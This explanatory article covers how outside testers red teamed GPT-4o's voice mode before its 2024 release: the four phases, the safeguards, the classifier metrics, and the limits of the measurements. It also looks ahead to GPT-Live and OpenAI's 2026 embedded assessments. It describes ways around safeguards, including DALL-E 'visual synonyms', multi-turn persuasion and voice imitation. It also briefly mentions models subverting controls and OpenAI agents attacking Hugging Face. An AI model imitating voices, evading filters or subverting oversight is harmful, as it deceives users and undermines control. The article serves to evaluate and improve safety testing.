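# How OpenAI red teamed GPT-4o's voice mode before its 2024 launch

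## What GPT-4o's voice mode was and why it needed new tests

GPT-4o is an artificial intelligence model that the American company OpenAI announced in May 2024. It was the company's first model to take in and produce speech within a single neural network, and OpenAI used it to build Advanced Voice Mode, a new way of holding spoken conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT. The feature reached a small group of users in late July 2024, later than planned. In the months before, more than 100 people from outside the company had red teamed the model, which means they deliberately tried to make it misbehave, for instance by getting it to imitate someone or name a stranger from the sound of their voice. The main record of this work is OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, a report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards dated 8 August 2024.

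In July 2026, OpenAI replaced Advanced Voice Mode as ChatGPT's default with GPT-Live, a newer family of models that listens and speaks at the same time, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). McNeal reports in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (2026) that users can select the older mode until 11 December 2026. After that, OpenAI will keep it only for live video and screen sharing, until GPT-Live supports those.

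### The chain of three models

ChatGPT already had a Voice Mode before GPT-4o. *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the new model, describes the earlier Voice Mode as a chain of three separate models, which engineers call a cascade. A simple model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 generated a text reply from the transcript, and another simple model converted the reply into audio (text-to-speech, or TTS). Users waited an average of 2.8 seconds for an answer from GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds for one from GPT-4.

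This design lets engineers improve each part on its own, and *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, a 2025 survey of the field by Arora, Chang and colleagues, calls the cascade a strong baseline for many tasks. But only text crosses from one part to the next, as *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on speech models, points out. If a user says "lovely weather" in a flat voice during a storm, the transcript keeps the words but loses the tone, and with it the sarcasm. GPT-4 could not pick up tone, tell two speakers apart or notice a noise in the background. Nor could the voice assistant laugh, sing or sound sad, because the text-to-speech model received only words. Errors also accumulated along the chain, because if the first model misheard a word, GPT-4 had no recording to check it against.

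The bottleneck helped with safety, though. GPT-4 could not recognise a speaker's voice because it received only text, and it could not switch to another person's voice because a separate program produced the speech. Every reply was also text before it was spoken, so a filter built for written chat could check all of it.

### One network for everything

OpenAI trained GPT-4o as "a single new model end-to-end across text, vision, and audio", so the same network handles every kind of input and output. It can respond to speech in as little as 232 milliseconds. Its average is 320 milliseconds, which is close to the usual gap between two people in conversation and about a seventeenth of the time the GPT-4 chain needed.

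*How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that OpenAI's speech-to-speech system still relied on a separate turn detector, a tiny model that predicted when the user had finished talking. The large model could start work only after that. The detector relied on silence, so a pause for thought or a background noise could trigger a reply too early. This is why OpenAI now describes Advanced Voice Mode as turn-based.

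OpenAI calls GPT-4o "autoregressive", which means that it generates its output one small piece at a time and takes each piece into account when it produces the next. The company discloses little more about the architecture than that, but Arora and colleagues lay out the general recipe for models that generate speech this way. An encoder turns the incoming sound wave into a sequence of units, each standing for a short slice of audio. The central model takes the sequence so far and produces one more unit, which joins the end of the sequence, and the step repeats. A decoder converts the generated units back into a sound wave. Write *x* for everything in the conversation up to now, including the user's recorded speech, and a₁, a₂, … aₙ for the units of the reply. The probability that the model assigns to a whole reply is then a product:

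p(a₁, …, aₙ | x) = p(a₁ | x) · p(a₂ | x, a₁) · … · p(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

So each slice of sound depends on all the model's input and everything it has already generated. The formula doesn't separate the words from the voice. Arora and colleagues point out that a sound wave has no built-in division between its linguistic content and its other acoustic properties, and units detailed enough to rebuild natural speech will carry a good deal of both.

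### Why the design brings new risks

The user's voice now reaches the model, so a user can play it a recording and ask who is speaking or what accent the person has. A user can also ask how intelligent the speaker is, and the model may answer even though intelligence cannot be determined from audio.

Such models may pick up how someone is speaking but make little use of it in their answers. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) traces speaking style through four audio-language models. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal signals, and from the late stages of the audio encoder these could identify the style with roughly 82 to 85 percent accuracy. The models' answers made much less use of it. What a model was trained to do mattered most for whether its answers followed the sound or just the words. The finding may not apply to GPT-4o, but it is a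 reason not to assume that a model which receives a tone of voice will respond to it. It offers little reassurance about privacy, because the right question might still draw out information that is inside the network. Whether it does depends largely on how the developer has trained the model to answer.

GPT-4o predicts the voice it speaks in, whereas the old chain used a fixed voice. OpenAI allows GPT-4o to speak only in preset voices, which it made with voice actors. It trained the model to match a sample of the chosen voice placed in the system message, the instructions that come before a conversation. But the user's voice is part of the same context, and little besides training makes the model continue in the preset voice instead of the user's. In testing, it occasionally imitated the user's voice. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for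 AI Models and Systems*, give this unintended imitation as their example of a new risk that red teaming uncovered. The ability to produce arbitrary voices would also be useful to a fraudster, and a model that can generate arbitrary audio might reproduce copyrighted music.

Other harms do not appear in a transcript. If the model answers a question about train times in a copy of the user's own voice, the written answer looks ordinary, and a test that scores only the text would find nothing wrong. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and lists unexpected voices, background noises and sound effects as things that text does not capture. The tests and filters that the company had built for written chat could still check GPT-4o's words, but not how it sounded.

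For text and images, OpenAI found no risks beyond those it had already described for GPT-4 and GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The new testing therefore concentrated on speech.

### Red teaming

A 2023 US executive order, which Ahmad and colleagues quote, describes red teaming as an organised search for a system's weak points, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. A company can use its own staff as an internal red team or bring in external red teamers, as OpenAI has done for its major models since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. External red teamers bring expertise the company may lack, such as knowledge of a language or profession, and have less of a stake in the result.

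Computers can run thousands of test questions overnight, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that human testing helps most where no reliable benchmark exists yet, and where developers have too little experience with a system to know what an ideal benchmark would measure. This fairly describes speech-to-speech models in early 2024. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. If a tester gets the model to imitate their voice, more testing is needed to find out whether this happens once in a hundred conversations or once in a million.

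### Safeguards inside and around the model

Developers train a model like GPT-4o in two broad stages. In pre-training, it learns from a very large amount of data, in this case web pages, code, images and audio up to October 2023. Post-training then uses example responses and human preferences to shape how the model behaves, including what it refuses. OpenAI filters some harmful material out of the pre-training data, but finds that most of the effective testing and protection happens after pre-training, because filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

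OpenAI divides GPT-4o's safeguards into model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards are trained into the model during post-training. For example, GPT-4o itself declines when a user asks it to identify a person by voice. System-level safeguards are added around the model in the finished product. One is the voice output classifier, a separate program that compares the generated voice with the chosen preset while the model is talking and stops the output if the two do not match.

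A trained refusal is a strong tendency, and a persistent or inventive user may find a way past it. A separate classifier does not depend on the model behaving well, but it catches only what its developers built it to look for and does not fix the underlying fault. OpenAI still counts unintentional voice imitation as a weakness of GPT-4o and relies on the classifier to end the conversation when it occurs. Because the two safeguards fail differently, it matters which one a test examines. Two years later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), red teamers stress-tested GPT-Live's safety training without any system-level safeguards to see what the training achieved alone.

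Precision and recall measure how well a classifier works. If testers give a classifier 1,000 clips of the model talking, 50 of them in the wrong voice, it might flag 60 clips, 45 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged clips that are real cases, is 45/60, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of real cases that it catches, is 45/50, or 0.90. The 5 wrong voices it misses reach the user, and the 15 false alarms cut off speech that was fine, which is one form of what OpenAI calls over-refusal. Developers can usually raise either precision or recall by making the classifier more or less sensitive, but this lowers the other. Precision also depends on how common the real cases are. In everyday use, a wrong voice is presumably much rarer than 50 in 1,000, so for the same number of clips the classifier would raise about as many false alarms but far fewer correct ones, and its precision would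 drop.

### The system card as evidence

OpenAI had already published system cards for other models, including GPT-4 and DALL-E 3. The GPT-4o card covers topics from training data to medical knowledge, but much of it deals with speech. It describes the main speech risks that OpenAI saw, what the company did about each, and, for most of them, some measurement of the result. OpenAI says its list of risks is illustrative and not exhaustive.

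The system card calls for caution because OpenAI wrote it about its own model. The company chose the tests, scored them, and decided which results to publish, and several of the speech figures come from internal datasets. The external red teamers only partly address this problem, since their findings reach readers through OpenAI's summary. The card also includes assessments by two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, but these covered GPT-4o's capacity to act autonomously and to scheme, not the risks of its voice mode.

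The card also includes unfavourable results. OpenAI reports that the deployed model still mishandled about one in six requests where it should have identified the speaker of a famous quotation, and that noisy or interrupted audio appeared to weaken its safety behaviour. A company has little reason to invent results like these, so they probably deserve more trust than the perfect scores near them.

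## Who the outside testers were and what they were given

More than 100 people from outside OpenAI tested GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. According to OpenAI, they spoke 45 languages between them and had backgrounds in 29 countries. The expertise they reported covered 26 fields. Some of these are clearly relevant to a model that hears and speaks, such as linguistics, persuasion, child safety and biometrics (recognising people from physical traits like the voice). Others, such as chemistry and finance, have little to do with sound.

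The range is so wide partly because the group tested more than the voice. Several scientists tested GPT-4o in their own fields, and one found that it could follow research-level quantum physics. OpenAI does not say how many testers worked mainly on voice. The number may be well below 100, although every version of the model they received could talk.

The card's acknowledgments list 97 testers and three organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Virtue AI. METR and Apollo Research did not test the voice, and they did their work after OpenAI had released GPT-4o's text output. OpenAI counts "more than 100" testers but does not explain why it names only 97. Perhaps a few preferred to stay anonymous. OpenAI adds that taking part is not an endorsement of its policies or its plans for releasing the model.

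The roughly one hundred testers spoke 45 languages between them, but many of those languages probably had only one or two speakers in the group, and testers may not have tested in every language they spoke. A single speaker could notice that the model has an odd accent in a language, but not tell whether this also happens with other people's voices.

### How OpenAI chose the testers

Ahmad and colleagues define an external red team as people from outside the company, who sometimes collaborate with it. By this definition, testers are external even if the company picked them, set their task and wrote up the results, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

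The definition covers individuals who know a subject or are good at breaking systems, academic groups, specialist firms, and members of the public who compete for a bounty. The long list of individual names suggests that GPT-4o's testers were mostly of the first kind.

OpenAI's own staff generally decide first which areas need testing, because they have seen the early test results and know what the new model can probably do. Ahmad and colleagues recommend that each area start from a question about who might harm whom, and how. The company then looks for people who can answer it. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to misleading pictures and bias. The outside testers can then narrow the areas of testing or add to them.

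Age, gender, education, location and language also affect the choice of testers. These matter more directly for a speech model than for a text chatbot, because the same question sounds different when different people say it. Each GPT-4o tester brought a different voice, and presumably a different microphone and room, so a varied group made the test material more varied. OpenAI later reused the testers' recordings because of this variety.

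Red teamers have to think like attackers and spend hours with harmful material. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalised groups, and call for fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. The GPT-4o card does not mention which of these the testers received.

### The four phases

The campaign had four phases, each with a different version of the model. A checkpoint is a version saved during development, and a candidate is a version the company might release.

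| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | Input | Output | Conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single-turn |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single-turn and multi-turn |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and candidates with improved safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Multi-turn |
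| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio | Multi-turn, in real time |

In the first three phases, the testers accessed the model through an internal OpenAI tool. In phase 4, they used Advanced Voice Mode in the ChatGPT iPhone app, much as a customer would.

In phase 1, ten testers had single-turn conversations with the model, in which the tester sends one message, gets one reply and starts over. Testers can still learn a good deal about a new kind of model this way, for example by playing it a recording and asking who is speaking, or by listening for a reply in the wrong voice. OpenAI first mentions safeguards in phase 2, so the phase 1 model probably had few or none. Ahmad and colleagues see this kind of early access as a way to learn a model's underlying risks in time to influence its training. But an early model tends to be hard to use and less helpful than the finished one,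 and what testers find may be out of date by the release.

In Phase 2, testers could hold multi-turn conversations with the model. They could rephrase a request the model had refused, insist on it, or spend five minutes setting up a game in which the request seemed natural, none of which is possible in a single-turn test. A longer conversation also puts more of the user's speech into the context from which the model generates its reply, which matters when testing whether the model copies the user's voice. Because the model now had some safeguards, testers could look for ways around them and for harmless requests that it now refused. They could also combine images with speech, for example by showing the model a photograph of a stranger while asking about a voice.

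In Phase 3, OpenAI more than doubled the number of testers and let the model produce images as well. It had improved the safeguards by then, so the tests could show whether those changes had worked. OpenAI used the results to improve the safeguards further.

The larger group also had a better chance of meeting rare faults. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, and the testers hold *n* conversations in total, the chance that at least one of them meets it is

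1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ten testers could easily miss a fault that 65 would probably find. For example, if a fault occurs once in 1,000 conversations and each tester holds 20 of them, ten testers have about an 18 percent chance of meeting it at least once, and 65 testers have about a 73 percent chance. (The figure of 20 is invented, because the card gives no count.) This calculation treats all conversations as alike, but a skilled tester steers towards trouble, and some faults may appear only with certain voices.

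In Phase 4, testers talked with the model in real time on a phone. The card lists live conversation only for this phase. In live conversation, people hesitate, talk over the model, speak from noisy streets, and interrupt spoken answers, and those interruptions are hard to study any other way. Testers could also point the phone's camera at things, since the model now accepted video. OpenAI asked them to compare the final candidates too, and they reviewed and tagged their conversations afterwards in the internal tool.

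The app also matters because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, testers can judge system-level safeguards only in a version that includes them. One such safeguard is a classifier that cuts the model off when it speaks in the wrong voice. The card describes phase 4 as the full iPhone experience, which suggests that at least some of these safeguards were running, though OpenAI does not list them. Even so, a version that has not reached the public may lack the monitoring and account bans that would apply to real users.

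When OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, outside testers were still testing the GPT-4o API. Other companies use the API to build the model into their own products.

### How many people came back

The four phases had 170 places in total. OpenAI counts "more than 100" people, so many of them probably took part in more than one phase, though 170 different people would also fit that description.

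If there were 100 testers, which is close to the 97 names in the acknowledgments, 70 of the 170 places would have gone to people who already had one. Phases 3 and 4 had 130 places in total, so at least 30 people would have been in both. Between 30 and 70 people would have taken part more than once, depending on how the other phases overlapped. If there were 130 or more testers, phases 3 and 4 could have had no testers in common.

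The number of testers who took part in more than one phase affects how to read the later phases. Someone who broke the model in phase 2 can try the same trick in phase 4 and see at once whether anything has changed. A newcomer cannot make that comparison, but brings a new voice and new ideas, and may try things that an experienced tester has stopped trying. OpenAI does not say how many testers returned or when each phase took place, so the balance between returning and new testers is unclear.

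### What OpenAI asked them to do

The testers' tasks were to explore what the model could do, assess new risks, and stress-test the safeguards as OpenAI built them. The company wanted them to concentrate throughout on what speech input and output had added.

In an earlier case, red teamers working on DALL-E found that they could get round its defences against sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", which are descriptions of harmless things that look like forbidden ones. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI strengthened the defences before releasing the system. A filter's designers may need other people to find the words they failed to block.

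Ahmad and colleagues write that when OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often lets testers try what they like. In more structured campaigns, it tells them what subject to test, what kind of attacker to imagine and how to report their findings. The instructions may also describe the model's known abilities and existing safeguards. Testers usually record the exact prompt and response, the type of problem and how serious they consider it, sometimes with a note on why. The GPT-4o card does not reproduce the instructions its testers received, but the three tasks suggest a mixture of open and structured work.

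The testing covered 13 categories of risk. Some were familiar from written chat:

- disallowed content, such as violence, self-harm and illegal erotic material
- misinformation and disinformation
- bias
- private information
- copyright
- the model's abilities in the natural sciences

Others were new with speech, or changed when the model could hear and talk:

- identifying a person
- working out where someone is
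- ungrounded inference, meaning claims about a speaker that audio alone cannot support
- sensitive trait attribution, meaning claims that audio could plausibly support, such as the speaker's accent
- fraud and impersonation
- perceiving emotions, and leading users to treat the model as human
- differences between languages

A list like this helps a company make sure that somebody looks at each known problem, but it also steers people towards the problems the company already has in mind. GPT-4o's occasional imitation of its users fits the list only partly, because "fraud and impersonation" suggests a user who wants the model to copy a voice, and here nobody had asked it to. The testers found it anyway, so they evidently had room to notice problems that were not quite on the list.

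### How independent the testing was

Ahmad and colleagues list "independent assessment" as one of the four purposes of external red teaming. They argue that outside experts strengthen trust in the results by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest.

The outside testers of GPT-4o were only partly independent. They had less of a stake in the result than OpenAI's own staff, but the company chose them, decided which versions they would see, and judged which of the responses the testers collected broke its policies. OpenAI also wrote the published account, so readers might not learn everything the testers reported.

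The testers may also have interests of their own. Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access gives red teamers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. They are concerned about fairness to everyone else, but the advantage also gives testers a reason to want another invitation. That does not mean that anyone held back, since finding a spectacular fault may well be the best way to get invited again.

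Publishing the testers' names counts in OpenAI's favour, as does including unfavourable results in the card. Journalists and researchers can ask the testers what they saw, if the testers' agreements let them answer. OpenAI says in a blog post on external testing that confidentiality and publication terms govern its work with third-party testers.

OpenAI, rather than the outside testers, decided whether GPT-4o was safe enough. It judged the remaining risk of unauthorised voices to be minimal by its own standard. The campaign is therefore better evidence that OpenAI looked hard for problems than that it solved them. Ahmad and colleagues themselves conclude that red teaming should go together with "externally specified thresholds" and ways of holding developers accountable for the risks that testers discover.

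### Invited testers and uninvited ones

One alternative is to let anyone report a flaw. A company publishes rules for testing its products, promises not to punish people who follow them, and agrees to respond to their reports. The company no longer controls who tests the products or what they look for. Millions of people use the finished product, with far more voices, languages and bad phone lines than a hundred testers can supply. If people may publish their findings after a fixed time, the company cannot quietly drop an awkward one.

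The promise not to punish people is important because OpenAI's usage policies forbid users to circumvent its safeguards, and the company monitors for violations and acts on them. A researcher who tried without permission to make Advanced Voice Mode speak in the wrong voice could lose their account for doing much the same thing as an invited red teamer.

Early, confidential access has advantages that open reporting lacks. The ten people in phase 1 tested a model that OpenAI could still retrain and could hardly have released to the public in that state. Users can report a fault only after it has had the chance to hurt someone. Secrecy is also legitimate because methods for getting round safeguards are useful to fraudsters as well as engineers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict control over such information for this reason.

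A small group with early access is probably the better choice for discovering that a new model sometimes copies its users' voices, and it worked in this case. To check a company's claim that its safeguard now catches every copy, it makes more sense to let people test the released product without asking the company first.

GPT-4o's testers started with early checkpoints and worked for almost four months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. GPT-4o's testers worked only by talking to the model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes this as the usual arrangement, in which outsiders mostly test through an external interface and do not see how the company runs its systems internally. For most voice risks, this limit seems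 to matter little. A tester can find out whether the model will name a stranger from a recording by asking it. But to check how well a classifier works, an outsider would want to see the recordings that OpenAI tested it on.

### GPT-Live's red teaming in 2026

OpenAI organised the work differently for GPT-Live, its newer family of voice models. Internal and external red teamers began very early, with a version that had received no safety training, which gave the company a baseline. They then did two more rounds as OpenAI improved the safeguards. In all three rounds, they tested the model without system-level safeguards around it.

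The baseline improves the method. A model that refuses to identify a speaker after safety training may have refused before it too, and testers can't tell unless the model was also tested before that training. GPT-4o's early phases may have given OpenAI some of this information, but the card does not describe them as a baseline of this kind.

OpenAI learned from the early round that sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm needed work. The model complied with policy by default in areas including voice cloning and impersonation, whereas for GPT-4o OpenAI had to build a separate classifier to catch imitated voices. The categories had also changed, and now included voices that sound like a child's, scams and manipulation, and distortions of the audio itself.

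GPT-4o's red teaming included a round in the finished app, but the GPT-Live card does not describe one. The released version of GPT-Live checks what users and the model say during a conversation, and can interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message or end the call. Tests without these safeguards cannot show whether they activate at the right moment, or how often they cut off someone who has done nothing wrong. OpenAI may have tested the safeguards in other ways.

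The GPT-Live card also gives much less detail about the testers than the GPT-4o card, which lists the size of each phase, the number of languages and countries, and the testers' fields. The GPT-Live card mentions testers "across languages" but not how many testers or languages there were, or how many of the testers came from outside OpenAI. OpenAI concludes that the later rounds confirmed its safeguards were robust, but publishes no supporting figures from the red teaming. The 2026 campaign looks better designed than the 2024 one but provides weaker public evidence.

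### The embedded assessors of November 2026

OpenAI has since begun to give a few outsiders much deeper access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announces that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine the company's work from the inside. Two months earlier, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

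None of the four published assignments mentions voice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. The other two assignments appear in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's announcement. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models.

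This is because OpenAI wants the programme's first assessments to concentrate on models during training and internal use. GovAI had recommended much the same in September, giving priority to alignment and to the monitoring and permissions of AI agents inside the company. Dangers in these areas can arise before a model has any customers, whereas a voice assistant that imitates its user, or tells them who is speaking in a recording, does its harm after release.

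The terms are still a useful comparison because they cover publication. Transluce will write its own report and have editorial control over it. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will disclose which access requests the company refused. Apollo Research will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The GPT-4o card mentions no such rights for the people who tested the voice mode.

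OpenAI still keeps a good deal of control. It must approve individual Transluce staff and decides whether they get further access. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. In September, OpenAI had also set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that these include time to fix problems before publication.

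Critics consider the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more of its staff.

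For the voice mode, recordings would probably matter more than internal messages. To check OpenAI's claims about wrong voices, an assessor would need the classifier, the audio OpenAI tested it on, and the right to publish any cases it missed. The four organisations could negotiate something like this in a later phase, but it is not among the tasks they have announced.

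## How testers' findings were turned into measurements

Suppose a tester plays GPT-4o a recording of a stranger and, after five minutes of arguing, gets the model to name the speaker. The conversation shows that the model can fail this way, but not how often, because its answers are partly random and the same words might get a refusal the next time. It also can't show whether retraining the model later helped. To measure that, OpenAI needs a fixed set of requests to give both versions and a rule for deciding which answers count as failures.

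OpenAI describes its preparation for the launch as open-ended discovery by testers, followed by "turning the identified risks into structured measurements". The GPT-4o system card doesn't trace any single finding from discovery to measurement, but its speaker identification test shows most of the steps.

### From a conversation to a score

Before scoring the model on requests to identify a speaker, OpenAI decided that it should refuse when only the voice could identify the person, and comply when the words were a famous quotation. Refusing all such requests would have stopped the model from helping a user who hears someone recite "four score and seven years ago" and wants to know whose words they are. OpenAI scored the two kinds of request separately, because with a single score, a model that refused everything could look quite good.

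OpenAI built several of its tests in response to the testers' conversations, and in some cases it used what it had learned from them to generate synthetic data aimed at a particular problem. It doesn't say whether it used this data for testing, training or both. A model trained on examples similar to the test questions can score well and still fail when a real user phrases things differently.

OpenAI then used both programs and people to mark the model's answers against criteria such as whether the model had refused or whether its answer broke policy. Yes-or-no questions like these make marking fast and fairly consistent, but they lose detail. For example, an answer that gives a stranger's name counts as one failure, and so does an answer that also says where the person works.

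Finally, OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4o with the version it released. Speaker identification scores rose by 14 points for requests the model should refuse and 12 points for those it should answer. These gains suggest that the training worked, but they don't measure how often real users run into the problem, because the test consists entirely of requests to identify a speaker, which most people rarely make.

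The reliability of a score also depends on the number of examples behind it, which the card doesn't give for its speech tests. If a model behaves correctly in a fraction *p* of cases, and a test contains *n* independent examples, the typical error in the measured score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a test of 100 examples has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the measured score would usually land between 84 and 96 percent. With 1,000 examples, the range shrinks to about 88 to 92 percent. Perfect scores are also uncertain, since a model that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 100 examples without a failure.

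OpenAI also sometimes ran the testers' recordings directly through a safeguard to check whether it worked across different voices and examples. Because the recordings included several languages, OpenAI could see that the voice output classifier performed better in some languages than in others.

### Reading written tests aloud

OpenAI already had many written tests of knowledge and safety, and software to score them. To reuse these tests for speech, it converted the questions to audio with text-to-speech systems, mainly its own Voice Engine. It then gave GPT-4o the audio and scored the text of the answers. It evaluated how the answers sounded only in tests of the voice itself.

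One question that the card presents as suitable for this treatment asks how much more light a telescope with an aperture of 50 cm can gather than an eye with a pupil of 5 mm. It is easy to follow by ear. The light gathered depends on the area of the opening, and so on the square of its diameter:

(500 mm / 5 mm)² = 100² = 10,000

The scorer therefore checks the transcript of the answer for 10,000. Suppose GPT-4o answers 900 instead. That would be correct for a telescope with an aperture of 15 cm, so Voice Engine may have slurred "fifty" into "fifteen", or GPT-4o may have misheard clear speech. The test marks GPT-4o wrong even if Voice Engine made the mistake. Someone would have to listen to the recording to find out which system was at fault. OpenAI acknowledges that mistakes in these tests may come from either one.

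The card's example of a bad input is a question about two operations on polynomials. T multiplies a polynomial by *x*, and S differentiates it. The question is clear enough on paper, but its arrows consist of a hyphen and a greater-than sign, which a speech program may read out literally. The brackets are worse. The question tells the reader to interpret (ST)(p(x)) as S(T(p(x))), and read aloud, both can come out as "S T of p of x". The instruction then sounds like an empty repetition, although it is there to fix the order of the operations, which changes the result:

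S(T(p)) = (x·p)′ = p + x·p′

T(S(p)) = x·p′

A model that heard the question this way could apply the operations in the wrong order and get the wrong answer, even if it did the calculus correctly. A person reading the question aloud to a friend would probably say "do T first, then S".

OpenAI left out or rewrote such questions before converting them to speech, and did the same with text whose layout depends on spacing or symbols. It reasoned that people are unlikely to say such things to Advanced Voice Mode. This is fair for estimating everyday quality, but the scores give little information about how well the model works for a student who reads algebra homework to a phone.

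Errors in the synthetic speech lower scores on knowledge tests but may raise them on safety tests. If GPT-4o can answer 90 percent of clear questions, but Voice Engine garbles 5 percent of the questions and GPT-4o gets all of those wrong, it will score 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent. In a safety test, a model that can't make out a request for dangerous instructions can't supply them, and its confused reply may count as safe even if it would have complied with a clear request.

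Synthetic audio may be perfectly clear and still differ from real users' speech. Someone asking about self-harm might whisper or cry, while a synthetic voice may read the question in much the same tone as the one about the telescope. Real users also talk to the model from cars and crowded kitchens. OpenAI says its synthetic tests may not capture things such as intonation, emotional tone, background noise and several people talking at once, and any of these could change how the model behaves.

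Scoring the transcript also misses faults in the sound of the answer, so OpenAI used separate classifiers to check the generated audio.

### The accent test

Synthetic speech is useful for testing because engineers can change the voice without changing the words. Recordings of real users differ in what people say as well as how they say it, so a lower score for one group might only mean that its members asked harder questions.

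OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o served people with different accents equally well. It had trained the model on a varied set of voices to achieve this. In the test, GPT-4o always answered in the same preset voice, Shimmer, while Voice Engine read the users' side in 30 different voices. Three were OpenAI's official system voices, and the other 27 came from samples of English speech that OpenAI had gathered in two data collection campaigns. These speakers were of different genders and came from a wide range of countries.

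OpenAI measured the model's abilities with four existing tests:

- TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions
- part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions
- HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage
- LAMBADA, in which it supplies the missing last word of a passage

OpenAI used 12 MMLU subjects, including anatomy, sociology, virology and world religions, and left out those with a lot of mathematical or scientific notation. It used a random sample of questions from each of the four tests, so it warns against comparing the scores with published results.

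GPT-4o did "marginally but not significantly worse" with the 27 voices than with the system voices across the four tests. OpenAI also ran an internal set of conversations to check whether the model followed its rules and refused requests consistently for different voices, and found no overall variation.

The result is encouraging, but "not significantly worse" means only that the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The smallest difference the test could have detected depends on the number of questions, which the card does not give. If the 27 voices did slightly worse on all four tests, that would be weak evidence at best of a real difference. Four independent tests would all come out that way by chance about one time in sixteen, like four coin tosses all landing tails, and these tests are not independent because they use the same voices.

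Averages can also hide a bad result for one person. If GPT-4o scored 27 points lower with one of the 27 voices and the same with the rest, the average would fall by one point. The card compares the group of human voices with the group of system voices, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-4o did badly with any one accent.

The test used Voice Engine's synthetic versions of the 27 people's voices, not recordings of them asking the questions. If Voice Engine copies the pitch and quality of a voice better than its accent, the questions may have been easier to understand than if the real speakers had asked them. People with different accents may also hesitate in different places, choose different words or use different grammar, which a test with fixed wording will miss. It seems safer to read the result as evidence that GPT-4o handled variety in synthetic English voices than as evidence that it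 works equally well for everyone who speaks English.

The test gives even less information about the 45 languages the outside testers spoke. A Nigerian speaker's English may show whether GPT-4o can handle a Nigerian accent, but not whether it understands Yoruba or refuses dangerous requests in Yoruba. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's performance varied widely between languages even in writing. On a translated set of school science questions, it scored 94.8 percent in English, 86.5 percent in Swahili and 65.8 percent in Yoruba. Speech recognition and pronunciation could add to these gaps. OpenAI says future versions of the accent test should include other languages, with a range of accents in each.

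Extending the test to more languages would take more than translating the questions. Voice Engine would have to speak each language well, and in several accents, or its errors would count against GPT-4o. Someone who knows the language would need to check the audio, and OpenAI had testers who could have helped.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-Live in 2026

By the time OpenAI released GPT-Live in July 2026, people had been talking to Advanced Voice Mode for almost two years. Some had agreed to share their recordings to help improve the models, so OpenAI no longer had to rely on invited testers and old written questions. It built two new sets of safety tests for GPT-Live, one from these recordings and one from synthetic prompts, both targeting areas where Advanced Voice Mode was weak.

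For the tests based on real conversations, OpenAI first checked that it had permission to use each recording and that the user had not since deleted it or opted out. It also removed personal information and took steps to hide the speaker's identity. It then transcribed the audio, generated the new model's response and judged whether the response was safe. It is unclear from this description whether GPT-Live heard the recording or only read the transcript. If it only read the transcript, the test used real users' words without their voices, and so did not resolve the earlier concern about intonation and background noise.

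For the synthetic tests, OpenAI generated requests from its safety policies and related guidance. It aimed for cases near the boundary of what the policies allow and cases that might rarely appear in users' recordings. It then converted the text to speech and played it to the model. It had used the same method in 2024, but with prompts from existing text tests.

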